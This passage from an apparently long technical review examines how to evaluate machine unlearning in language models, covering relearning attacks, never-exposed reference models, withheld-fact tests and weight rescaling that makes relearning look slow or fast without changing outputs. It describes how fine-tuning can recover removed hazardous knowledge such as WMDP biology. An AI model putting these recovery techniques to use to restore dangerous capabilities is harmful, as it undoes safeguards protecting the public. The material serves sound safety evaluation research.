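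A comparison inside one model takes little compute, and it matches the size, the architecture and the rest of the training. Its weakness is that some classes are easier to learn than others. One unlearned class will be learned fastest of six by chance a sixth of the time, so the method needs many trials, or a retrained model to confirm that the class isn't unusually easy. Matching individual facts can reduce this problem for language models.

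### When nobody can afford the reference

Deeb and Roger's objection still applies to large language models, which are too expensive to pretrain again just to check an unlearning method. Yong and colleagues accept this and don't propose retraining as a routine test.

The objection is weaker when the forgotten material came from fine-tuning, because the evaluator can return to the base model and repeat only the fine-tuning without that material. Xiao and colleagues did this on a small scale with a version of Stable Diffusion personalised to draw two particular people. Repeating the fine-tuning without one of them took about 16 minutes. They then fine-tuned both this retrained model and a model unlearned with SalUn on public photographs of the omitted person until the generated pictures resembled that person closely enough. This took 65 steps on average for the retrained model and 20 for the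 SalUn model.

Synthetic facts, such as those in TOFU, make the same approach possible for language models. Fine-tuning a model without a particular fictitious author takes little compute, so an evaluator can train ten reference models, tune the relearning run on some of them and check whether a test wrongly detects knowledge in a model that has none.

Invented facts are a poor substitute for knowledge from pretraining. A model learns an invented birthplace late in training, from a few sentences, and nothing else the model knows depends on it. It learns virology from thousands of documents that overlap with the rest of biology. Unlearning might remove the birthplace but only suppress the virology, and an experiment on invented facts wouldn't reveal the difference.

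Small replicas pretrained with and without some material come closer to this comparison. Experiments with these replicas showed that a model can match a reference's outputs and still have a head start in relearning, and there is no obvious reason why larger models would differ. But the replicas can't be used to determine the size of the head start in a particular large model, because results change with scale. Yong and colleagues found that SCRUB cut accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-100 class to 0.4% in an 18-layer network but left it at 67.8% in a 50-layer network of the same family.

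UNDO also had less of an advantage outside the small models. When Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about 2 billion weights, it slowed relearning on WMDP but lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88 points, and other methods achieved a similar tradeoff. They suspect the repair was too short, because it used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. Their replicas were also unusual because Korean made up half of the original model's training text, whereas dangerous biology is a tiny part of a normal corpus.

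A laboratory that already pretrains small models to plan a large one could train some of them on filtered data at modest extra cost. If the excess recovery stayed about the same across several model sizes, a careful extrapolation to the large model would be reasonable. If it changed direction, as SCRUB's results suggest it might, the laboratory would know not to trust such an extrapolation. Deeb and Roger avoid the need for a second model by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing the others.

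## When fast relearning only shows that the material is easy to learn

An evaluator without a never-exposed reference has only the unlearned model's own curve to go on. A simple model of relearning shows how little that curve can settle. Suppose the error on the forgotten material shrinks by the same proportion at every step:

error after *t* steps = *e*₀ exp(−*rt*)

Here *e*₀ is the error before the run and *r* is the rate of relearning. The time it takes for the error to fall to a target *E* is

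*T* = ln(*e*₀/*E*) / *r*

One model starts with an error of 0.5 and relearns at an exponential rate of 0.1 per step, while another starts with an error of 1 and relearns at a rate of 0.143. Both reach an error of 0.1 after about 16 steps (ln 5 / 0.1 ≈ ln 10 / 0.143 ≈ 16.1), although the second starts with twice the error and relearns at a 43% higher rate.

The full curves distinguish the two models. After 8 steps, their errors are 0.22 and 0.32, and on a plot of the logarithm of the error, *e*₀ sets the starting height and *r* the slope. But the second model's slope would be the same whether the material is easy to learn or earlier training made the model faster. Comparing it with a model that never saw the material can separate these explanations. If the never-exposed model also learns at a rate of 0.143, the second model has no advantage, and the material is simply easy. If the never-exposed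 model learns at 0.1, earlier training has made the second model faster.

Information can also survive without raising *r*. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a single weight that starts at 0. The correct answer is either +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared distance between the weight and the answer. The model trains once on the answer and then repeatedly on examples whose correct value is 0. Each of these later steps shrinks the weight by a fixed proportion.

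With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the weight to +0.1 or −0.1, and 50 more steps shrink it to a magnitude of about 0.0005. The answer can still be read exactly from the weight's sign. If the model then trains on the answer again with a step size of 0.05, it needs 23 steps to reach a loss of 0.05, the same number as a weight never trained on the answer. Without the 50 steps in between, it would need 21. All three cases have the same *r* and differ only in *e*₀. By Deeb and Roger's definition, nothing has been removed, but a relearning test would show no savings.

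### Answers the model can work out

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can answer many questions about TOFU's authors without having trained on them, even though the authors are invented. The paper compared a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on all 200 authors with one trained on only 180, asking each the 400 questions about the other 20. GPT-4o judged whether each reply revealed specific information that nobody could guess from the question alone. The model trained on all 200 authors revealed such information for 98.25% of the questions, and the one trained on 180 did so for 23.75%.

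For example, the retain-only model correctly replied that Hsiao Yun-Hwa belongs to the LGBTQ+ community and that Aysha Al-Hashim has occasionally written historical fiction. It also correctly said that nobody has adapted Adib Jarrah's books for the screen, but that would be a safe guess for most authors, so the judge may have been a little lenient. Kim and colleagues think the model learned patterns from the 180 authors that also hold for the 20 left out.

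They conclude that matching a retain-only model isn't a sufficient goal for unlearning, and they try to stop the answers from appearing at all. That makes sense for a developer who wants to keep a chatbot from giving out the information, but an evaluator measuring retention still needs the retain-only model. This model can't have retained anything about authors it never trained on, so the evaluator needs to subtract its 23.75% from the score.

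Most unlearning methods in the same experiment went well below that level. RMU brought the rate down to 4%, NPO to 8.5%, and gradient difference to zero. The RMU model's replies to these questions were also very unlike what the retain-only model would write, which suggests that RMU had damaged its ability to answer them at all. If a relearning run only repaired that ability and the rate rose from 4% to 23.75%, the recovery rate would be (23.75 − 4) / (98.25 − 4), or 21%, even if the model had retained no knowledge.

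Subtracting the retain-only reference model's gain won't correct this, because that model already starts at 23.75% and doesn't need the repair. The evaluator should compare final scores as well as gains. It also helps to test every question beforehand on several models never exposed to the material, and drop any question that one of them can answer.

This screening is still needed when the questions are made harder. Kim and colleagues also rewrote each question in five ways that left out the author's name. On these versions, the fully trained model revealed information 15.6% of the time and the retain-only model 3.6%. Both rates were much lower than before, but the retain-only model's rate was still nearly a quarter of the fully trained model's.

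### Secrets that take one to three steps

Some material is so short that almost any model will learn it at once. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a tiny language model with about 810,000 weights until it could complete a secret sentence with near certainty. One secret was the five-digit number 88492. They edited different parts of the model to suppress the secret, then trained the model directly on the secret until the secret's probability rose above 90%.

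| Part of the model they edited | Steps to recover the secret |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrices in the attention layers | 1 |
| Feed-forward block | 3 |
| Value matrices and feed-forward block | 3 |
| Embeddings (the vectors that represent each character) | 2 |

Rupa and Andy argue that a secret that returns in one step was never removed. The table can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't include a model that never saw the secret. If such a model also needed one to three steps, the results would not show whether the edited models had retained anything. The unedited model can't serve as this reference because it already knew the secret. It should have needed no steps but took two, which suggests that differences of a step or two mean little here.

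Their second argument is that a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, could still distinguish the secret from other text after the editing. But they acknowledge that this probe was bound to score perfectly on a model with only one secret. In a separate control, they set the embeddings of the secret's characters to zero, which reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. If that is the same embedding edit as in the table, the model relearned the secret just as fast even when the probe could not detect it.

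Rupa and Andy also trained the edited model for 50 steps on ordinary background text without the secret, and the secret's probability stayed below 0.3%. It stayed below 1.6% in a model with random initial weights, while in the unedited model it was 99.998% after one step. So the direct relearning run may simply have taught the edited model a five-digit number, though this result doesn't prove that the secret had been removed.

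Rupa and Andy had built something close to the missing reference for another experiment, which used a version of the model with nine secrets. They trained this reference model on the openings of the secret sentences, with a new random ending each time, so it learned the format but no fixed secret. They report no relearning time for it.

Even with a reference, a run this fast can hide a real difference. Suppose the error starts at 1, the target is 0.1, and two models relearn at rates of 1.5 and 1.2. They need 1.5 and 1.9 steps, which both round up to 2. With a tenth of the learning rate, both rates would fall to about a tenth, and the counts would be 16 and 20.

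### Familiar names and familiar answers

A model may quickly relearn that Ilse Marrand was born in Tartu because it retains her name from other text or has often given "Tartu" as an answer, even if it has not retained the link between the two. Zhou's experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B separates memory of the link from familiarity with the name and the answer more carefully than the other experiments described here.

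Zhou invented 576 facts by combining 6 kinds of question, 8 possible answers to each and 12 names for every answer. A typical fact is that Myrorak's element is zoridium. To exclude lucky guesses, Zhou first asked the untrained model about each candidate fact and threw out the 12.6% for which the model already ranked the intended answer first. Zhou used 384 of the remaining facts to set up the experiment and 192 for the final test.

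Zhou then gave the model different training histories. The table shows one of the five wordings for each kind of statement.

| Condition | What the model trained on |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium. Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha. |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha. Dalooq's element is zoridium. |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium. Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha. |
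| Fresh | Nothing about this fact, which comes from a separate set of 192 |

Learned and Control differ only in whether the model ever sees the link. The Wrong condition tests another explanation, that the model had become practised at answering questions about Myrorak's element, whatever the answer. Across different training runs, every fact appeared in each of the first three conditions, so a fact that was unusually easy to learn couldn't favour any of them.

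Zhou then trained all versions on the same stream of new facts, which included none of the old ones. The main test came after 100 steps, where Zhou had found the most forgetting that still left the model working properly. For each fact, Zhou trained a separate copy of the model on two newly worded statements of the correct answer and tested it with other wordings.

The score starts from the probability *p* that the model gives to the correct answer when it has to choose among the eight possible ones. Zhou converts this to log-odds:

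*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

*L* is −1.95 for a model that guesses evenly (*p* = 1/8) and 2.20 at *p* = 0.9. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. For each condition, Zhou averages the gains in *L* from the start of the relearning run to steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Savings are the average gain in one condition minus the average gain in another.

| Comparison | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean (nats) |
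|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned − Control, main experiment | 0.160 | 0.209 | 0.162 | 0.177 |
| Learned − Control, repeat with all three histories | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.081 | 0.170 |
| Wrong − Control | 0.022 | 0.009 | −0.036 | −0.002 |
| Learned − Wrong | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.117 | 0.171 |

In the main experiment, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for all three seeds. Savings of 0.177 nats mean that the odds of the correct answer grew by an extra factor of about 1.19 if the model had learned the link before. This effect is small, since going from an even guess among the options to 90% takes 4.1 nats. It was also brief, with the difference in probability largest around the second step and almost gone by the sixteenth.

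The Wrong condition gave no advantage over Control, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the savings, though it still could. A model that has learned "queltrium" has a competing answer to overcome, which could have cancelled out a benefit from practice. Zhou found signs of such interference and therefore treats Learned minus Wrong as an upper limit on the savings. A better control would make the question familiar without teaching any particular answer, which Zhou leaves for later work.

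### How much of the learning cost prior learning saved

Zhou estimates that earlier training saved about 18% of the steps needed to learn a fact, counting steps until the correct answer has a probability of 0.9. The Learned condition needed about 0.69 fewer steps than Control, and the median Fresh fact took 3.7 to 4.0 steps.

The 18% and the 0.177 nats measure different things. The savings in nats subtract each condition's starting score, but the number of steps to reach 0.9 doesn't. In the exponential model, that number depends on both *e*₀ and *r*. The Learned condition was still 0.38 to 0.43 nats ahead of Control before relearning, so some of the 0.69 steps may come from knowledge that an ordinary test could already detect rather than from faster relearning.

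Zhou checked whether the starting difference could also explain the savings in nats. He first estimated the savings for facts with no starting advantage, then compared Learned and Control facts that started at similar levels. The savings stayed positive in every case, and the second method gave larger values than the raw ones (0.222 to 0.264 nats). Both methods are less reliable where few facts in the two conditions have similar starting scores.

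Subtracting the starting score is misleading when the model has forgotten very little. Before the stream of new facts began, the savings were −4.89 nats because the model already knew the Learned facts almost perfectly and had little left to gain, while it still had to learn the Control facts. Someone who hadn't seen the starting scores would mistake this negative result for slow relearning.

The gap between Control and Fresh is the part that comes from familiarity with the name and the answer. Writing *T* for the number of steps to reach 0.9,

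*T*(Fresh) − *T*(Learned) = [*T*(Fresh) − *T*(Control)] + [*T*(Control) − *T*(Learned)]

The last bracket is the 0.69 steps. Zhou's graph of the relearning curves shows the total on the left, but the paper doesn't report the first bracket, familiarity. Its size could matter a lot to an evaluator who had only Fresh facts for comparison. If, for illustration, Fresh facts took 3.8 steps, Control facts 3.0 and Learned facts 2.3, that evaluator would report savings of 39%. More than half of those savings would be due to familiarity, though the link itself would still save 18%.

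Even this gap would not measure some kinds of familiarity. Before training on the Fresh facts, the model had trained on hundreds of others of the same sort, so it already had plenty of practice with invented names and facts.

These results come from one model and three seeds. In the repeat with all three histories, one of the three intervals for Learned minus Control included zero. The forgetting was also only partial. A harsher procedure reduced the starting difference to about 0.09 nats, but did so by breaking the model, and Zhou discarded the result.

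The result is hard to apply to unlearning mainly because the model forgot by going on to learn other things. Gradient ascent or RMU would act directly on the facts to be forgotten, which could leave much larger savings, or none. The 18% therefore doesn't estimate what unlearning leaves behind, but the design would work just as well after unlearning. An evaluator could teach a model Learned and Control facts, apply the unlearning method to all the names involved, and compare how fast the correct links return.

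### Fast relearning without any information

A model can relearn quickly even when its activations reveal nothing about the answer. In the simplest example from Rosati and colleagues, the input *x* is either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is *x* itself. The model multiplies *x* by a single weight *a*, which starts at 0, so its output is always 0. The loss is (*a* − 1)²/2, and one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves *a* to 1, after which the model is always right. The model had no earlier training on this task, and it learned in one step because the input already contained the answer.

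They built a larger version with Pythia-160M, a small public language model. The task was to sort news articles into four topics. They left the language model itself unchanged and added a small head that computes

*z* = *A*(*sBh*)

where *h* is the model's internal summary of an article, *A* and *B* are matrices and *s* is a scaling factor. A final classifier then reads *z*. They set *A* to zero, so *z* was zero for every article whatever the value of *s*, and then trained only *A*. The table shows the median number of steps to reach 70% accuracy, over five seeds. Guessing would give about 25%.

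| *s* | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 6 |
| 0.125 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 51 |
| 0.03 | 136 |
| 0.02 | 306 |
| 0.015 | more than 500 |

All these models gave identical outputs before relearning, and none of their values of *z* carried any information about the topic. They differed only in how strongly a change in *A* affected the output. Multiplying *s* by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by the square of that factor. The slower rows fit this well. Reducing *s* from 0.03 to 0.02 should make relearning take 2.25 times as long, and 136 × 2.25 = 306. Raising the learning rate to match would restore the fast curve at every scale above zero.

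### Rewriting the weights without changing the model

A similar effect is possible in ordinary language models. In each attention layer, a query matrix and a key matrix determine how much one token influences another, and only their product affects the result, so multiplying all the query weights by a number *α* and dividing all the key weights by *α* leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

The rewriting changes how the model learns. Take a model with two weights, *q* and *k*, whose output is *qk*. A small gradient step changes the output by an amount proportional to *q*² + *k*². If both weights are 1, that sum is 2. If *q* is 4 and *k* is 1/4, the output is still 1, but the sum is about 16, so the same learning rate changes the output about eight times as fast. In the exponential model, *r* would be about eight times as large, although the model's knowledge would be unchanged.

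Rosati and colleagues tried this on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. They trained it to classify news articles and then made it unlearn the difference between world news and business news, by pushing its activations for both topics towards its activations for other topics. Accuracy on the two topics fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, close to a coin toss. They then retrained several models on the two topics with plain gradient descent, until accuracy reached 75% and the loss was low enough.

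| Model | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| Random weights | more than 1,000 |
| Pretrained, never trained on the news task | 75 ± 5 |
| Unlearned (three seeds) | 252 ± 67 |
| Unlearned, seed 0 | 280 |
| Unlearned, seed 0, rewritten with *α* = 32 | 25 |

Before the rewriting, the unlearned model took more than three times as long to relearn the task as the pretrained model, which had never trained on it, took to learn it. Its Anamnesis Index would be 3.7, which is no sign of retained knowledge. After the rewriting, it took a third as long as the pretrained model, and an index of 0.33 would normally count as strong evidence of retention. The rewriting did not change the model's outputs or its layers' activations.

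Neither verdict is reliable. Rosati and colleagues rewrote only one unlearned model and not the reference, which might have become faster too. The reference also wasn't well matched, since it classified only 34% of articles on the retained topics correctly, compared with 96% for the unlearned models. And nobody showed that the unlearned model was free of information about the two topics. The experiment shows that relearning speed can change elevenfold with no change in the knowledge stored in a model, but it doesn't show how much knowledge this model had retained.

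They also applied the rewriting to two 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*, one pretrained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. They trained both models on about 1,170 WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, with three seeds.

| Model | *α* | Median steps to 60% accuracy on the training questions | Final accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% |
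| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% |

The rewritten filtered model learned as fast as the original unfiltered one, and the rewritten unfiltered model became the slowest of all. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may give little or no protection once the evaluator accounts for this effect. Their results don't fully support this, because they sped up only the filtered model and slowed down only the unfiltered one. A fair comparison would tune *α* separately for each model, as it would the learning rate. The unfiltered model might then learn faster than the filtered one again.

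An attacker can rewrite the weights in one pass, without any data, so slow relearning from the released weights is weak evidence of safety. A developer could make a model look well unlearned by choosing an unfavourable *α*. To measure retention, an evaluator could rescale the query and key weights in every model to a common size before the run, and still try several learning rates. This wouldn't cover every possible rewriting of the weights. The mathematics above applies only to plain gradient descent, and the effect may be larger or smaller with AdamW.

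### Whether useful features count as retained knowledge

In the Pythia experiment, *z* contained no information about the topics, but Rosati and colleagues had first trained the head on labelled news articles. They then set *A* to zero and kept *B*, which had learned to pick out features useful for sorting articles. Whether the fast relearning at *s* = 1 shows retained knowledge depends on whether those features count as knowledge.

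A feature that helps a model learn an answer arguably shouldn't count as knowledge of that answer. Suppose Ilse Marrand's biographies taught a model to represent Estonian towns in a way that makes them easy to link to people, and unlearning then removed her link to Tartu but left this ability. Nothing in the model would help anyone find out where Marrand was born. The model would relearn "Tartu" quickly once someone supplied it, but it might have learned the wrong answer, "Narva", just as quickly.

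Much of a model's usefulness also comes from its features. General pretraining, which included no training on the news task, saved BERT-Tiny over 900 steps when learning it. An unlearning method that removed this advantage would have to remove much of the model's general ability to read, which developers want to keep.

One can argue that these features count as retained knowledge. If they formed during training on the forget set, a model retrained without that set wouldn't have them, so they are part of the influence that unlearning should remove. They also fit the working definition of retained knowledge, because they make relearning faster. For a skill, they may be most of what a model can retain. A model that can identify everything relevant in a virology problem but can't take the last step to an answer has kept most of what the developer wanted to remove, even if it scores no better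 than chance.

The two answers fit different requests. Someone who wants a model to forget their birthplace cares about the fact, and it does them little harm if the model keeps features that would work equally well for any other town. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill has to care about the features. Features from general pretraining shouldn't count in either case, because the matched reference has them too. Lee and colleagues' Korean-trained student is a mixed case, because some of its speed may have come from a general ability to learn languages.

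For facts, an evaluator can distinguish retained knowledge from ease of learning by adding false answers to the relearning test. One copy of the unlearned model trains on the true town, "Tartu", and another on a false one, "Narva", with the true and false towns balanced over many people so that neither set is easier to learn. If both copies learn equally fast, their head start over a never-exposed model comes from features or familiarity. If the copy trained on true answers learns faster, the model has kept something about the facts themselves. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal follows the same idea.

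Skills can't be made arbitrary in the way facts can, so tests of skills have to rely mostly on the comparison with a never-exposed model. For facts, a simpler precaution is also available, which is to test the model on facts withheld from the relearning run. Useful features alone can't let a model produce an arbitrary birthplace that the run never mentioned.

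## Testing facts that the relearning run never shows

Suppose a developer trains a model on the birthplaces of 100 invented novelists, each drawn at random from a list of towns, and then makes it unlearn them. An evaluator retrains the model on 80 of the birthplaces and asks about the other 20, including Ilse Marrand's, which is Tartu. If the model answers correctly, it can't have learned that from the relearning run, which didn't include her. One correct answer could be a lucky guess, but if the model gets most of the 20 right, those birthplaces must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

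Learnability raises the score in an ordinary relearning test, so the evaluator has to estimate its effect and subtract it. That correction isn't needed in this test, provided that the 80 birthplaces don't help the model guess the other 20. The test also resembles a worthwhile attack, because the attacker gains facts they didn't already have.

Retraining on some facts can bring back others if the unlearning method suppressed them all in the same way. Undoing the suppression for 80 novelists should then largely undo it for the rest.

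### Deeb and Roger's test

Deeb and Roger call the shown facts *T* and the withheld facts *V*. The developer unlearns both. The attacker gets the unlearned weights and *T*, and tries to answer questions about *V*. The best unlearning method is then

*U*\* = argmin over *U* of max over attacks of E[accuracy on *V* of Attack(*U*(*θ*), *T*)]

where E averages over random ways of splitting the facts. The developer looks for the method that leaves even the best attack with the lowest accuracy. Nobody can try every attack, so any single one gives only a lower bound. A high score shows that the information was still there, but a low score may just mean that a better attack exists. The attack that Deeb and Roger study is fine-tuning on *T*.

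They used four sets of facts:

| Dataset | Content | Source of independence | Learned in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Years of major 20th-century events | Separate events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions in ten subject areas | *T* and *V* come from different areas | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Overlapping questions removed | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Random birth years for random names | Random assignment | Fine-tuning |

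WMDP needed the most work. Some of its questions test a skill, such as reading computer code. Others repeat each other; for example, two are about the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger removed the skill questions and any pair with similar wording, which left 785 of the 3,260 questions.

In each dataset, *T* had 628 questions and *V* had 157. Deeb and Roger used plain statements of the facts to unlearn them from Llama 3 8B, then used multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model. For unlearning, they tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on every wrong option as if it were true. The main results include only models whose accuracy on retained facts had fallen by no more than 5%. For each model, they tried six learning rates and took the highest accuracy on *V* over six epochs, averaged over two choices of *V*. They put the margin of error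 at 5.5 percentage points or less.

Their recovery rate is a simple ratio, not the share of lost accuracy that the term meant in earlier sections:

recovery rate = accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on *V* of the original model after retraining

For the three datasets learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% with every method. Making the unlearning more aggressive didn't help much. On Years, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten facts even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained facts to 25%.

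The ratio slightly overstates the attack's success because it doesn't subtract guessing. Suppose the original model scores 80% on four-option questions. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of 70.4%, but guessing alone would score 25%, a recovery rate of 31%. Measured from the guessing level, the attack recovered (70.4 − 25) / (80 − 25), or 83%, so most of the knowledge was still there by either calculation.

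The 88% is a 2024 result for three methods and may not hold for newer ones. Some later work also tests withheld facts. Xiao and colleagues did so and found that MCU modestly reduced relearning. Their scores aren't directly comparable with the 88%, which is a percentage of the original model's score on Deeb and Roger's own questions.

### The birthdays that didn't come back

The result was different for Random Birthdays. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, those rates mean accuracy was little better than guessing. These two methods may have removed the birthdays from the model.

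Deeb and Roger suspect that learning facts in fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, in ways that are easy to reverse. If so, tests on invented facts such as TOFU's can make an unlearning method look better than it would on knowledge from pretraining. But only one of their datasets contained facts taught by fine-tuning, and those facts were also random, unlike the facts in the other datasets.

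An earlier version of the dataset gave the opposite result. It accidentally repeated some names with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the unlearned information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the team replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods. A small error in the dataset can evidently change the conclusion, so evaluators should check for repeated names before they split the data.

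### Recovery without any forgotten examples

A stricter version of the test leaves the whole forget set out of the relearning run. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tried this in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They made a classifier unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes, then fine-tuned it only on the pictures it was supposed to keep.

A network can recognise a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that particular picture, so a model retrained from scratch gets almost all typical pictures right and there is nothing to recover. The team therefore chose atypical aeroplanes, of which the retrained model recognised slightly under half.

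Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and training on random labels, brought accuracy on the forgotten pictures down to around 50%, close to that of the retrained model. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning left the retrained model's accuracy almost unchanged.

After fine-tuning, the unlearned model ended about 50 points above a model retrained without the forgotten pictures. If fine-tuning had merely repaired a damaged classifier, the two should have ended at about the same level. Learning more about aeroplanes from the 4,500 that remained in the retain set should have helped the retrained model too. The team also found the effect with atypical pictures drawn from all ten classes, so a growing tendency to answer "aeroplane" can't explain it.

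Siddiqui and colleagues then replaced the retain set with test pictures that the classifier had never trained on. Recovery was a bit weaker, especially when the run included few or no forgotten pictures. Some of the recovery therefore seems to depend on reusing the original training data, which an outside attacker may not have.

They also found that the methods most vulnerable to this attack left the weights close to those of the original model. Adding random noise to every weight and then fine-tuning on the retain set made the classifier much more resistant, and so did a method that pushes the weights away from their original values. But the most resistant methods had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

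### Relearning from related text

Language models can also recover forgotten answers from text that doesn't contain them. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues made Phi-1.5, a small language model, unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then retrained it on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked for the other books. One author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After 30 steps of retraining on text that included only the first title, the model produced the second.

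| Relearning steps | 30 | 48 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Phi-1.5 without earlier TOFU training | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of attempts that recovered a missing title. The zeros in the last row show that the relearning text didn't reveal the titles. A closer reference model would have been trained on TOFU's other 190 authors first, so that it was equally used to this kind of question. But practice with the format seems unlikely to lead a model to a title like *Le Petit Sultan*.

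The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on models that had gone through only a little unlearning, but more unlearning made the titles harder to recover.

Hu and colleagues suggest that this happens because many unlearning methods lower the probability of each word in a forgotten sentence given the words before it, but don't necessarily break the links between the words. If relearning makes the first part of a sentence likely again, the rest may become likely too.

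They tested this on Llama-2-7b with long lists of common first names. In some lists, "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark". After the model had memorised the lists, they made it unlearn them until it never produced the pair. They then retrained it on the same lists, but cut each one off at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared. The table shows how often the pair came back.

| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
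|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Stronger links came back sooner, and a pair that had appeared only once didn't return at all. This may help explain the random birthdays, since nothing else in the data connects one person's birth year to another's. It also means a run of fixed length can miss weaker links. An evaluator who stopped after 7 steps would have found very little even for the strongest link.

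The surrounding text also mattered. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, while lists of women's names did so 20% of the time and gibberish 9%. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" also brought the pair back only 9% of the time, even though "Anthony" should have triggered "Mark".

Another experiment by Hu and colleagues is closer to a real attack but harder to interpret. They used gradient ascent to make the language model Zephyr-7b unlearn WMDP's dangerous subjects, then retrained it on general paragraphs based on public articles, filtered to remove answers to the test questions. GPT-4 rated the quality of the model's written answers from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 1.27 to 6.2. But before relearning, the model's text was barely readable. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model writing coherent sentences again, which an overall quality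 rating doesn't distinguish from recovered knowledge.

### Sentence structure and topic

The BLUR benchmark compared relearning texts with high, medium and low relevance to the forgotten topic, and found that relevant text worked best. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that the texts differed in length. BLUR trained for one pass through each text, so the longer ones gave the model more updates. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every text and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even *Lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler text, worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

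That comparison scored answers by their ROUGE-L similarity to the original model's answers, so a model can score higher just by writing normal sentences again, without recovering any facts. The TOFU experiment is more convincing because it counts an answer as correct only if it contains an author's exact full name.

For that experiment, Yoon and colleagues made Llama-2-7b-chat unlearn ten authors. They tested it on questions where it had to name an author from a description, and retrained it on one of two other sets of questions.

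| Questions | What they ask | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The name of a forgotten author, given a birthplace and date | Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti |
| Same topic | Other details about the forgotten authors | He was born in Kuwait City |
| Same structure | The name of a retained author, given similar details | Hsiao Yun-Hwa |

They measured similarity of structure by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another:

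similarity = 1 − number of changes / length of the longer string

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the same-structure set and 0.23 for the same-topic set.

Relearning on questions with the same structure brought back more names than relearning on questions about the same topic for all three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB). After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-topic questions recovered no names in relearning runs of up to 47 steps, while the same-structure questions recovered some after a few updates. SCRUB had suppressed the names earlier in unlearning than the other methods, but the same-structure questions restored them completely.

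A model trained without the ten authors went through the same two relearning runs. It gave none of their names at 0, 11, 23, 35 or 47 steps. This control was especially necessary for the same-topic questions, which contain the authors' names and some of the details in the test questions, so a person could work out several answers from them. The control model did not, perhaps because language models often fail to use a fact in the opposite direction from the one they trained on.

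The two sets also differ in another way, because the same-structure questions are about authors the model was supposed to keep, while the same-topic questions were part of the forget set. The model may have learned more readily from facts it still knew. A set of name questions about other forgotten authors would help to separate this effect from that of question structure.

Yoon and colleagues also looked at which parts of an answer the unlearning had suppressed. The forgotten answers repeat phrases such as "the author's full name is", followed by a name that appears in only a few of them. They compared the model's average loss on the two parts:

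loss ratio = loss on the repeated phrase / loss on the name

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the model was losing the phrase faster than the name. Relearning any answers that contained the same phrase made the phrase likely again, and the name followed. This is close to what happened with "Anthony" and "Mark".

If that is the cause, varying the wording should make unlearning more thorough. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the forgotten questions in many ways before applying gradient ascent. The loss ratio then settled near 1, and after 50 steps of unlearning, the same-structure questions no longer recovered any names. The model also kept more of its other abilities.

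But those relearning questions still used the old wording. Their similarity to the rewritten forget set was only 0.22, about the same as for the ineffective same-topic questions in the first experiment. A fairer test would relearn from questions about other authors in all the new wordings. Until someone runs that test, the names might still be in the model and just be harder to recover.

Evaluators should use the same format for the shown and the withheld facts, as Deeb and Roger did by using multiple-choice questions for both. A run that recovers nothing when trained on encyclopedia articles may do much better when trained on questions and answers.

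### When the shown facts give the others away

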